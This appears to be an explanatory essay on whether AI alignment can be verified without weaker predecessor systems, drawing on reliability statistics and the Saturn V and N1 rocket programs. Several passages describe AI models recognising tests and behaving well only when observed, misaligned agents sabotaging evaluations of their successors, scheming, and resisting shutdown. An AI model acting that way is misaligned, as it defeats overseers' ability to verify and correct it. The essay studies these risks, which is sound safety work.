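# Can AI Alignment Be Verified Without Iterating on Weaker Predecessor Systems?

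## What it means to verify alignment with or without weaker predecessors

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, even when it could do otherwise. Another common definition, which appears in Singapore AISI's July 2026 research agenda, *Singapore Consensus 2026*, covers a system's goals, values and behaviour. Scientists still know little about what goals today's models have, if any, so most current research uses only the behavioural part of that definition and counts a system as aligned if it behaves as its makers intend.

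Much of the difficulty in verifying alignment is that a model may behave well only because it lacks the opportunity or ability to behave badly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates a system's capabilities, meaning what it could do to undermine human control, from its propensities, meaning whether it would. Alignment concerns propensities. It also differs from control. A perfectly aligned system stays under control, but an unaligned one may too if the safeguards around it are strong enough for its capabilities.

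Verification means gathering enough evidence, by test, inspection or proof, to justify relying on a stated property of a system. Developers sometimes present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Jan Leike, who was then co-leading OpenAI's project to align superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than people), distinguished two kinds of methods in an August 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. Some train a system to be more aligned, and others measure how confident people should be that the training worked. Developers have to keep the two separate, because a system trained on the test used to evaluate it can pass without being aligned.

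Even a well-guarded test may fail to distinguish a system that follows human intent in general from one that follows it only under observation, because, as Leike pointed out, the two look exactly alike while someone is observing. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, makes this a practical worry, since a model that can tell may behave differently during the test.

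### Testing the whole at once, and doing without predecessors

Suppose a baker who has only made single-tier cakes takes an order for a five-tier wedding cake. The baker could stack two tiers, see what goes wrong, then try three, and so on. This is incremental testing, which means trying a sequence of partial or less capable versions, each building on the last. In *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, Wernher von Braun recalled the rocket engineers' version of this approach, which was never to make more than one major change between test flights. The baker could instead build all five tiers a week early and drive them to the hall. This is all-up testing, which means trying the complete system in its final configuration from the first trial.

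The baker's earlier cakes are predecessors, and the wedding cake is their successor. Carry-over is the degree to which evidence or a method from a predecessor holds for its successor. For cakes, it varies a good deal. A recipe that tastes good in a small tin will taste good in a large one, but the baking time will need adjusting, and a single cake doesn't show whether a bottom tier can support four others.

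People often confuse whether engineers can test a complete system at once with whether anyone could trust that system without experience of earlier ones. A program can test a complete system at once and still rely heavily on predecessors. NASA did this when it flew the Saturn V moon rocket with every stage live on the first flight, after years of flying smaller Saturns.

It is also possible to have plenty of predecessors but no full all-up test, and AI developers are mostly in this position. A language model isn't assembled from stages, so nearly every test of one is a test of the whole trained network. But the tests leave out the rest of the final configuration, meaning the tools, permissions and real consequences that the system will have in use. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that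 researchers cannot safely put a possibly misaligned system where it could do serious harm and then watch. They have to rely on proxies instead, such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and experiments on weaker, safer models.

Doing without predecessors is also a matter of degree. It might mean having no earlier version of the same model, or no earlier models of any kind to learn from. No AI developer is in the second position, since every laboratory developed its training methods and evaluations on earlier systems. The practical question is therefore how much verification must rely on evidence from those systems, and the answer may differ between properties. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collected published results on how various risks change as models grow and found no single direction. In some studies, larger models were more likely to tell users what they want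 to hear (sycophancy), while in others, larger models were better at judging how likely their own answers were to be right.

### Failures that nobody can correct

In most engineering, a failed test costs money, but engineers learn from it, change the design and try again. Developers can likewise deal with most faults in today's AI models by retraining or withdrawing the model. A sufficiently capable misaligned system, though, might prevent them from doing either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown among the behaviours that misalignment could produce. Its definition of loss of control, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, covers situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

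Unlike a rocket or a cake, an AI system may help build its successor, which further complicates verification. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) describe how a misaligned AI agent with a role in AI development could influence the next model's training and sabotage the evaluations meant to catch the result. They call this a misalignment cycle, in which each generation inherits the misalignment and is more capable than the last. AI agents already have a role in AI development. According to Anthropic figures cited in the report, they led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. People still set the higher-level directions and decide what to deploy.

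The first critical try is the first run of a system whose failure nobody could survive or correct. An early source of the phrase is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay listing reasons to expect that advanced AI will end in catastrophe. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's later essay, *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), calls a try critical when "the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts". The reader's example is an asteroid on course for Earth. If there is time for several missions to deflect it, one can fail and another can still be sent before the deadline. But a shield close to Earth would get its first real test only when the asteroid arrives.

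A try can be critical even if it is very unlikely to fail. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* gives the example of a sip from a newly bought bottle of water. The sip is a first critical try with respect to deadly poison, because the drinker couldn't learn from failure, but poison is so improbable that nobody minds. For AI, Carlsmith ties the term to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. The advantage might belong to one system, to several that can coordinate, or to many that seek power separately at around the same time. Until AI systems have it, safety can rest on what they are unable to do, but afterwards it depends on their alignment.

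Carlsmith also distinguishes three claims that are often made together: that a particular attempt has to succeed, that nobody could learn from its failure, and that earlier work in safer settings will teach too little. Neither of the first two implies the third. People sometimes get complicated things right the first time because they have practised where they could safely make mistakes. The dispute over predecessors is about whether such practice can teach enough.

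### Methods that assume a next step

Most alignment plans try to keep each step small. Leike told 80,000 Hours that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, and proposed an easier problem instead: "how do you align the system that is the next generation?" For OpenAI's models, for example, that means aligning GPT-N+1. Leike reasoned that if people can solve this problem, then so can an AI system as smart as those people, provided they have aligned it. That system can align its successor, and the process can repeat up to superintelligence. Leike added that at every step, people must be confident that the new model is aligned enough to be trusted with alignment research.

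Several families of methods rest on some version of this assumption.

- Under iterative deployment, the policy in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a developer releases a system, learns from what goes wrong in use, and corrects the faults before releasing the next one.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, researchers train a stronger model on a weaker model's labels and measure how far it surpasses its teacher, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.
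- Automated alignment research uses AI systems to do the research needed to align their successors, so that each one, as Leike put it in another 2023 interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, works out how to align "the next iteration of itself".
- Extrapolation from small models means fitting a trend to them and predicting how a larger one will turn out, as in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), where researchers recorded a prediction for each larger model before measuring it.

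All of them need the successor to resemble the predecessor in the respects that matter. OpenAI says explicitly that its policy depends on its view of how AI progresses. If AI systems went abruptly from solving toy problems to changing the world, all developers could do beforehand is practice for that moment by treating weak systems more cautiously than seems necessary. If abilities grow continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI now thinks progress is continuous, though it describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

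Bowkis and colleagues describe automated alignment research as a chain. Agent N and human researchers gather evidence and estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The chain needs an Agent 0 that is not scheming, and the gaps between successive agents must be small enough for each agent to do the research that the next one requires.

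It also needs each assessment to be very reliable. If every assessment had a 95 percent chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were right, all ten in a chain would be right only about 60 percent of the time. In most fields, later experiments or practical use expose wrong assessments, and researchers correct them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment lacks safe feedback of this kind, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead to the deployment of a misaligned agent before anyone catches the mistake.

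AI systems can already help correct alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5 further trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 and brought it close to the released version's score on an alignment test. But the method needs benchmarks to improve against, and some failures have none. These failures may be new, or they may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to measure and still become dangerous in a more capable successor. A developer can therefore miss them even after correcting every known fault in a predecessor.

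### Evidence that bears on the question

Statistical theory applies to any system. If every trial in a run succeeds, the zero-failure bound is the highest failure probability still compatible with that result at a stated confidence level. Researchers can use this bound to work out how many successful trials a safety claim needs, and what they must assume to count a predecessor's trials towards that total.

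Past engineering programs can show whether anyone has built a complex machine that worked the first time all its parts ran together. A single success proves this is possible. Estimating how often it happens requires counting successes and failures across many programs, since people tend to remember the famous successes. Cases in which engineers relied on an earlier version and failed show which kinds of changes stop evidence about one version from applying to the next. However, a rocket can't detect a test and behave better because of it, as an AI might, so applying evidence from any of these machines to AI requires further argument.

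Experiments on AI models can measure carry-over directly, but only for models that exist and failures that researchers know how to score. The history of released models adds evidence from real use at scale, which experiments lack, and can show whether a correction made in one model lasted into the next.

A proof could in principle replace testing entirely, if someone could state the desired property exactly and prove that the system has it in its real environment. Inspecting a model's internals might provide part of the same assurance by showing why the model behaves as it does. Leike told AXRP that aligning a superintelligence would require much more confidence than a set of empirical evaluations can give. He hoped for some formal verification at that stage but said he did not know what would be feasible.

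## What testing can prove: the statistics of whole-system trials and inherited records

Suppose engineers run a complete system n times and it works every time. Let p be the probability that it fails on any one run, and assume that p never changes and that the outcome of one run has no effect on the next. The probability of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, such a run would be unlikely, and statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would produce it less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value left standing solves the equation (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

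p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This is the zero-failure bound at 95 percent confidence. For large n it is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. People who monitor the safety of medicines call this approximation the rule of 3. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

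| Trials, all successful | Highest failure probability still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Two successes therefore show very little. The Saturn V made two uncrewed flights before it carried people, and even if both had been perfect, the count alone would not have ruled out a rocket that fails three times in four. That doesn't mean anyone should have expected it to fail that often, because the formula uses only the number of trials and NASA's engineers had other evidence. Most of their confidence had to come from ground tests, calculations and the earlier Saturns.

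All-up trials have one statistical advantage. Because everything runs together, the bound applies to failures from any cause, including interactions nobody had thought of. In an incremental program, ten flights of ten different configurations test different things, so engineers can combine the results only by assuming that the differences don't matter.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

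Showing that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible for some systems. Aviation rules set a much stricter limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, and two papers published in 1993 explained why nobody can demonstrate that by testing.

A single unit that only just met the standard would run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, on average before its first failure. To show with 95 percent confidence that it meets the standard, testers would have to run it for three times as long without a failure. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a requirement ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years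 on average for the first failure.

Engineers also fix the faults they find, and one could try to extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

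Engineers tend to fix the faults that cause frequent failures early, so the faults that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Trial and error therefore works well on common failures but poorly on rare ones, however willing engineers are to continue.

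Redundancy can shorten the testing needed to show that a system is ultra-reliable, but only if the redundant programs fail independently. If three separately written programs vote on each answer, and each fails independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Without independence, testers have to measure the rate of joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing one ultra-reliable program.

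Littlewood and Strigini also took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with some degree of belief and revises it as evidence comes in. They showed that, for an observer with no initial opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has a t/(t + s) chance of running for another s hours without failing. The odds of lasting another t hours are therefore even, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first see the system run for a billion hours without failing. The alternative is to start with strong beliefs. If the target is a median of a million hours and there is time to test for only a thousand, the observer must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

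Some systems are clearly extremely reliable, but people learn this from years of use by many customers. Regulators have dealt with the limits of testing in different ways. Western aviation authorities check that developers followed good practice, rather than asking for statistical proof that their software is free of dangerous design faults. British nuclear guidelines, as Littlewood and Strigini described them, assumed that safety software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the required reliability.

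### Building confidence from limited operation

A more modest approach is to ask only whether the system will be safe for the next short period. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) gives the example of a new airliner, which might make about 1,000 test flights before certification. The Airbus A320 series had made 62 million flights by 2014, and nobody could predict that many safe flights from 1,000. But certification only has to cover the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and those months then provide the evidence for the next six.

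Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast such a rollout can go, with self-driving vehicles as their main example. They assume that each trip (or each mile) carries the same unknown probability of a mishap, that mishaps are independent, and that the vehicle and its use don't change. They also need one number from outside the test record, the probability that the system has no dangerous design faults, and they assume the worst about everything else.

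If that probability is 0.9, a period of operation without mishaps gives 94 percent confidence that a further period five times as long will also be free of them. The remaining 6 percent comes from faults of middling severity, because a very bad fault would probably have caused a mishap already and a very slight one probably won't cause one in the next period either. The worst case is a fault that had roughly a 30 percent chance of causing a mishap by now but didn't.

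A growing fleet uses up this allowance faster because more cars can do five times as much driving in less time. If vehicles enter service at a steady rate, one clean year supports about another year and a half of driving, compared with five years for a fleet of fixed size.

Much of the confidence still comes from the 0.9. To be 95 percent sure about a future a hundred times longer than the record, an assessor needs to be about 95 percent sure beforehand that the system has no faults, so the record contributes almost nothing. Bishop and colleagues think such a prior may be reasonable for a self-moving crane in a factory, whose safety monitor can be very simple, but not in general for vehicle controls that rely on machine learning. For those, they suggest starting from confidence that the failure probability is below a very small number. This works nearly as well over short periods.

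Their method also stops working after a single mishap, and it assumes that nobody alters the system. But developers often upgrade self-driving cars. The old version's safe driving is evidence for the new version's safety only if someone can show that the upgrade didn't make the car less safe.

### What a predecessor's record adds

*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) deals with that condition. It considers an old system, such as the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, being replaced by a new one that is thought to be better and does the same job in the same conditions. The assessor states how confident they are that the old system's failure probability is below some figure, and how confident they are that the new system is no worse than the old. The method then finds the most pessimistic result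 across every set of beliefs consistent with those two judgements.

In one example, the assessor is 99 percent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, and 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse. Before anyone tests the new system, its worst-case expected failure probability is 0.111. Nearly all of this is doubt. The 10 percent chance that the new system is worse and the 1 percent chance that the old one was worse than believed both count as certain failure. Ten clean tests of the new system bring the figure down to 0.005, and 1,000 bring it to 0.00104. (The numbers are illustrations, and the paper describes them as arbitrary.)

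After that, testing hardly helps. Even 10,000 clean tests leave the figure at 0.001, because the assessor's stated beliefs still allow that the old system only just met the 1-in-1,000 level and the new one is no better. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs grounds for thinking the old system was much better than 1 in 1,000. If the assessor also thinks there is an even chance that the old system had no faults, 10,000 clean tests reduce the worst case to 0.000037.

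Littlewood and colleagues prove that even when an assessor is certain that a new system is no worse than the old one, it is too optimistic to start by assuming the two are equally reliable and then update on the new system's tests. The old system might have been so bad that an equally bad replacement would soon fail its tests, while a better replacement could pass them and still not be good enough to use. In one of their examples, after 100,000 clean tests, the worst-case figure is about three times what this apparently cautious method gives.

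The same reasoning applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a self-driving vehicle moves to a setting where adverse conditions are rarer and completes 200 scenarios there without failing. With no record from the old setting, confidence that it is safe enough is 0.844. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises this to about 0.899, and adding more makes little difference. The level at which confidence stops rising depends on the assessor's starting beliefs, including how sure they are that the new setting is no harder.

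A simpler calculation shows why there has to be a ceiling. Let q be the probability that the predecessor's record applies to its successor. If it does, the successor's risk of failure is some small number r, which shrinks as the record grows. If it doesn't, the successor fails with probability f. The total risk is

q × r + (1 − q) × f.

Lengthening the old record can only push r towards zero, so the total never falls below (1 − q)f. If, again for illustration, q = 0.95 and f = 0.2, this floor is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. With 3,000 clean trials of the predecessor, r is at most about 0.001 and the total is about 1.1 percent. Another three million trials would lower the total by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

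*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes this point more generally. When a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the risk if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

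Evidence about q itself can move the floor. A long record of one predecessor doesn't provide it, but a history of several successions might, if what was learned from each version held for the next. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar question about methods of developing software. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 11/12, or about 92 percent, which is less than the 95 percent assumed above. Getting the total risk below 1 in 1,000 with f at 0.2 would require q to be at least 0.995, which would take 198 successions without an exception. Even then, the next succession would have to resemble the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

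Engineers usually try to raise q by keeping each change small. Littlewood and Strigini accept that a series of small improvements, each used long enough to build up a record, can in principle turn an ordinary product into an extremely reliable one. They doubt that this works for complex systems. Strengthening one part of a machine may shift the strain to another that was never designed for it, and in some large programs, after enough fixes, the next fix is as likely to do harm as good. Small steps are safer because engineers can test and correct each version before building the next. Their size alone does not lower the risk, since ten steps that each carry a 0.5 percent chance of breaking the link with the past are together about as risky as one step with a 5 percent chance.

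Tests of the successor itself are far more informative than further tests of its predecessor. In the example, a successor to which the old record doesn't apply fails one trial in five, so it has about an 11 percent chance of passing ten in a row. If the successor does pass ten, the probability that it is one of these bad cases drops from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the risk of failure on its next use drops from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. No number of further trials of the predecessor could reduce the risk this much. But people must be able to survive a failure in any of the ten trials, and the trials must be a fair sample of later use.

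### Exchangeability, and systems that can recognize a test

All of these calculations require a fair sample. Statisticians express this requirement as exchangeability. A series of trials is exchangeable if reordering the trials doesn't change the probability of any pattern of successes and failures. To draw conclusions about real use from tests, the tests and real uses must together form one exchangeable series, as if someone had shuffled them together and then picked some to observe first.

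Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence. If nobody knows how good a system is, each success is a reason to expect another, so to an observer the outcomes aren't independent, but their order still carries no information. The title of *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) makes a related point. But assessors still need some link between the tests and later use. Bishop and colleagues warn against predicting winter driving from summer trips, and note that a single test car cannot sample every region where a fleet will drive.

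With cars, the remedy is to test in winter as well. A system that can recognize a test is harder to deal with, because whether it is being tested then affects the outcome. Tests and real uses aren't exchangeable, since shuffling them together would change the pattern of failures.

Test recognition can severely weaken the zero-failure bound. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in real use, but recognizes 99 percent of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 of 3,000 tests would then show how it behaves in use. If all 3,000 were clean, evaluators unaware of this would conclude that p is at most 1 in 1,000, when the tests support a bound of only about 1 in 10. If the model recognized every test, the tests would support no bound. Evaluators would also have to estimate the 99 percent, which would be difficult if the model hid its suspicions.

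For AI, the number of trials matters less than whether the model would behave the same way outside the test. Butler and Finelli noted that testers can demonstrate extreme reliability if the system faces few demands in use and each test is quick. For a system that handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test, meeting their requirement takes only 16 days of testing. Evaluators can easily reach 3,000 trials with a language model, since they can put thousands of questions to it in an afternoon, but running more trials can't assure them that its behavior would be the same in use.

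A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models detect evaluations, gives the example of a model that behaves badly because it can tell that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If evaluators draw their tasks from the same mix that the model meets in use, an odd-looking task should arouse as much suspicion in use as in the test, and the results remain representative. Clues that appear only in tests can make the results unrepresentative. Whether such clues change what models do must be settled by experiment, but *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's awareness of its situation increased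 the covert behaviour that testers observed.

In the worked example, ten clean trials of the successor cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent. If the successor recognizes all ten as tests and behaves well for that reason, the risk stays at 1 percent. A predecessor too weak to recognize tests would give a more reliable record, but that record describes only the predecessor, and the successor may have gained the ability to recognize tests.

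The AI Security Institute tries to make its tests resemble real use. For its case study, it collected records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. This is possible for everyday work, which produces plenty of records, but a first critical try has no earlier real cases for evaluators to sample.

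## Complete systems tried all at once: Saturn V, N1, the Space Shuttle and a bank migration

The Saturn V is the best-known success of all-up testing. It had three stages, each with its own engines and tanks, which burned one after another and then dropped away. NASA originally planned to introduce working stages one at a time. Brainerd Holmes, who ran its Office of Manned Space Flight, had issued a plan in which the first flight would have a working first stage and two inert upper stages, the second would add a working second stage, and a fully working rocket would fly later. Bilstein (1980) estimated in *Stages to Saturn* that this step-by-step approach would have added about a year and hundreds of millions of dollars.

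George Mueller replaced Holmes in September 1963 and dropped the plan within two months. In *Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule*, a memo of 31 October 1963, he told the directors of NASA's three spaceflight centers that the first Saturn V should fly with every stage live and a complete spacecraft on top. He also wanted the first two flights to bring the spacecraft back into the atmosphere at the speed of a return from the Moon. Bilstein writes that the change moved the first crew from the seventh flight to the third, but the memo only allowed for a crew after two successful flights. The official schedule still put the first crew on the seventh, in April 1968.

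Mueller's main reason was the deadline. President Kennedy had promised a landing before 1970, and in an interview Mueller (1998) recalled that anyone could see from the existing test schedule that NASA would miss that date. Money mattered too, and the first sentence of Mueller's memo mentions budget reviews. Bilstein connects the decision with the pressure on President Johnson to cut spending, but Mueller sent the memo three weeks before Kennedy's death made Johnson president.

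### The argument over Minuteman and partial rockets

The idea came from missile programs. Mueller had managed technical work on several Air Force missiles. By Bilstein's account, engineers introduced all-up testing with one of them, the Titan II, and then wrote it into the plan for another, the Minuteman. The first Minuteman flew successfully in February 1961 with all three stages live, but the first attempt to launch one from an underground silo, that August, ended in an explosion.

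Arthur Rudolph, who managed the Saturn V program, doubted that this experience applied to his rocket. He showed Mueller same-scale models of a small solid-fuel missile and the Saturn V, and explained how much simpler the missile was than a huge rocket burning liquid propellants. Mueller replied, "So what?" Mueller could also have pointed to the Titan II, which burned liquid propellants, although it had only two stages and used no liquid hydrogen, one of the things that most worried Rudolph's colleagues.

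Those colleagues worked for Wernher von Braun in Huntsville, Alabama, and their rule of one major change per flight came from experience. They had fired dozens of V-2 missiles before the weapon was ready, and many remembered the early failures of the Redstone and Jupiter. One manager recalled their reaction to the memo as "shock and incredulity".

Mueller argued that a partial rocket would behave differently from the complete one. As von Braun retold it in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, water is so much denser than liquid hydrogen that upper stages ballasted with water would need far smaller tanks. The test vehicle would be much shorter than the real one, so its bending and aerodynamics would differ. Engineers could keep the true shape by filling full-sized tanks with hydrogen, but then they might as well burn it. Mueller also thought that preparing one stage to fly alone took a lot of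 work and still left engineers with the work of flying the whole rocket. A rocket could blow up at any stage, so each test might as well go as far as it could.

The argument is that engineers learn more from each rocket by flying all-up, although the first flight is no more likely to succeed. It holds only if a failure kills nobody and leaves enough time and money for another attempt. Von Braun accepted it on 8 November, writing that he saw no fundamental reason against flying all-up but asking NASA to keep a fallback plan. He also exaggerated his team's support, telling Mueller that they were solidly behind the idea.

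### What NASA had tested before the first flight

Much of the Saturn V had been tested on the ground or in flight before the whole rocket was assembled. Only the lower two stages were new to flight when it first launched. Ten smaller Saturn I rockets flew between 1961 and 1965 and showed that clusters of engines and liquid-hydrogen upper stages could work. Program officials had expected half of the ten to fail, but none did. The next model, the Saturn IB, had nearly the same guidance equipment as the Saturn V, and its upper stage was nearly the same as the Saturn V's third stage. In July 1966, a Saturn IB carried a television camera into orbit inside its hydrogen tank so that engineers could see whether weightless fuel would settle at the bottom before the engine restarted.

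Engineers had run those on the ground, with each complete stage bolted to a test stand. Boris Chertok, an engineer in the rival Soviet program, counted in his memoir *Rockets and People* at least three firings of every American engine before flight: two before delivery and a third after it was installed in its stage. The first-stage F-1 engines ran for an average of 650 seconds each on the ground before flight, and had to work for about 150 seconds in flight.

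Chertok distinguished between testing a few sample units, which shows whether a design works, and testing every unit that will fly, which catches manufacturing defects. Soviet engineers tested samples in much the same way as the Americans, but he wrote that the Soviet program took twenty years to catch up in testing every unit.

Von Braun's engineers also estimated the reliability of each part and required the product of these figures to stay above 99 percent. This calculation assumes that parts fail independently and leaves out faults in how they work together. The program looked for some of these faults on the ground too. In 1966 a full-size test model went to the launch pad for crews to practice with. In 1967 they rehearsed the countdown with the real rocket, which took three weeks instead of one. Valves in the first stage opened all at once rather than in sequence, moisture shorted cables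 in the third stage, and loading oxygen too quickly damaged parts of the second. Earlier that year, NASA had been working through a list of 1,200 problems at a planned rate of 80 a day. In June workers had to unstack the rocket because inspectors had found flawed welds in another copy of the second stage.

The rocket flew ten months later than Mueller's memo had proposed. It carried instruments for nearly 2,900 measurements, which mattered because the rocket, unlike a test aircraft, would not return for inspection.

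### Apollo 4, Apollo 6 and the decision to add a crew

The first flight, Apollo 4, lifted off on 9 November 1967. All three stages worked, the third stage restarted after coasting in orbit for about three hours, and the spacecraft survived reentry at nearly the speed of a return from the Moon. In the firing room, von Braun told Rudolph that he had not thought such a flawless flight possible on the first try.

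Apollo 6 followed on 4 April 1968 and went much worse. Late in the first stage's burn, the rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second, an effect engineers call pogo. In the second stage, one engine lost thrust and shut down, and faulty wiring then shut down a healthy engine beside it. The third stage reached orbit but failed to restart. Von Braun believed a crew would have come home safely, but the rocket could not have gone to the Moon with three engines out.

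In investigating the engine failures, engineers found temperature readings that pointed to a leak in a narrow fuel line leading to the igniter. They put identical lines through higher pressures, flows and vibrations than any flight should produce, and the lines held. They then tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, and all eight broke within 100 seconds. In ordinary air, the liquid hydrogen inside the line chilled it enough to liquefy the surrounding air, and this liquid air, trapped under a metal braid, damped the vibration. This had protected the line in every ground firing, but in space there was no air to liquefy. One successful all-up flight had not exposed the weakness either.

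Pogo, however, came from the rocket as a whole. The first-stage engines naturally pulsed about 5.5 times a second. As the rocket burned fuel and grew lighter, the frequency of its structure rose to about 5.25 times a second, close enough for the two vibrations to reinforce each other. NASA's *55 Years Ago*, an article about the decisions that followed, adds that two of the engines had been tuned to the same frequency by mistake. The remedy was to put helium into cavities in the oxygen lines, where it acted as a shock absorber.

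Twenty days after Apollo 6, the program's director, Samuel Phillips, recommended putting a crew on the third Saturn V. NASA's administrator agreed three days later, on condition that the rocket would fly without one if engineers could not fix the faults in time. NASA had only one clean flight and one bad one, so the case for a crew rested on knowing what had gone wrong. Engineers had reproduced the igniter failure on the ground, and in August 1968 they fired complete stages with both fixes installed. Mueller also had them search the records of both flights for missed anomalies.

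Dieter Grau, von Braun's head of quality, was still uneasy after contractors had nearly agreed that the rocket was ready. He asked for one more complete check, and his staff found numerous small mistakes. The lunar lander was behind schedule, so NASA decided to send the crew around the Moon without it. Apollo 8 launched on 21 December 1968, and the new igniter line and the pogo fix both worked. The igniter line had flown once before, on a Saturn IB, but the pogo fix was flying for the first time, with three men aboard.

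### The N1

The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, also had all its main stages live from its first flight. It flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and every flight failed before the first stage finished burning.

Nobody had ever fired that first stage as a unit. Leonid Voskresenskiy, the deputy responsible for testing, wanted a stand for it, which he estimated would cost a hundred million rubles and take three or four years to build. Sergei Korolev, the chief designer, refused. He told Chertok that he understood the benefits, but asking for the stand might put the whole rocket at risk and would delay testing until 1968 at the earliest. According to the space journalist Anatoly Zak, engineers did fire the engines of the second, third and fourth stages on stands near the town of Zagorsk.

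The engines were harder to test than American ones. They opened their propellant valves with small explosive charges, which work only once, so the factory fired a few engines from each batch and delivered others that had never run. The first stage had 30 of these engines, including six that Korolev had added because the rocket could not lift enough, and the upper stages brought the total to 42. Chertok recalled that even well-tested engines caused about two failures per hundred launches. If each engine independently had a 2 percent chance of failing, at least one would fail on 57 percent of N1 launches, compared with 20 percent of launches of the Saturn V, which had 11 engines.

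The N1's first stage could lose as many as four engines and still do its job, but a failing engine had to be shut down before it exploded. Chertok's department built a monitor to detect trouble and switch off the engine, along with the one opposite to keep the thrust balanced. The monitor needed four or five hundredths of a second to respond, and Chertok warned Korolev that nothing could be done about an engine that exploded faster than that.

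Before the N1's first launch, a Soviet research institute estimated its chances from the records of 30 earlier missiles and launchers. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight*, the estimate was barely more than 1 percent for completing the whole mission, or 16 percent on the most optimistic assumptions. The institute's director thought it would be political suicide to present these figures, so he had his staff leave out failures caused by poor quality control and operating errors, which raised the estimate to 67 percent. The launch commission met even that figure with silence, and its members decided to disregard the historical record and accept personal assurances from the head of each system.

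The N1 first flew on 21 February 1969. Almost immediately, electrical interference made the engine monitor shut down a healthy engine and the one opposite it. Vibration then broke two small pipes used for measuring pressure, leaking kerosene caught fire, and the fire damaged the wiring. The damaged wiring produced false signals, which made the monitor shut down every remaining engine 69 seconds into the flight.

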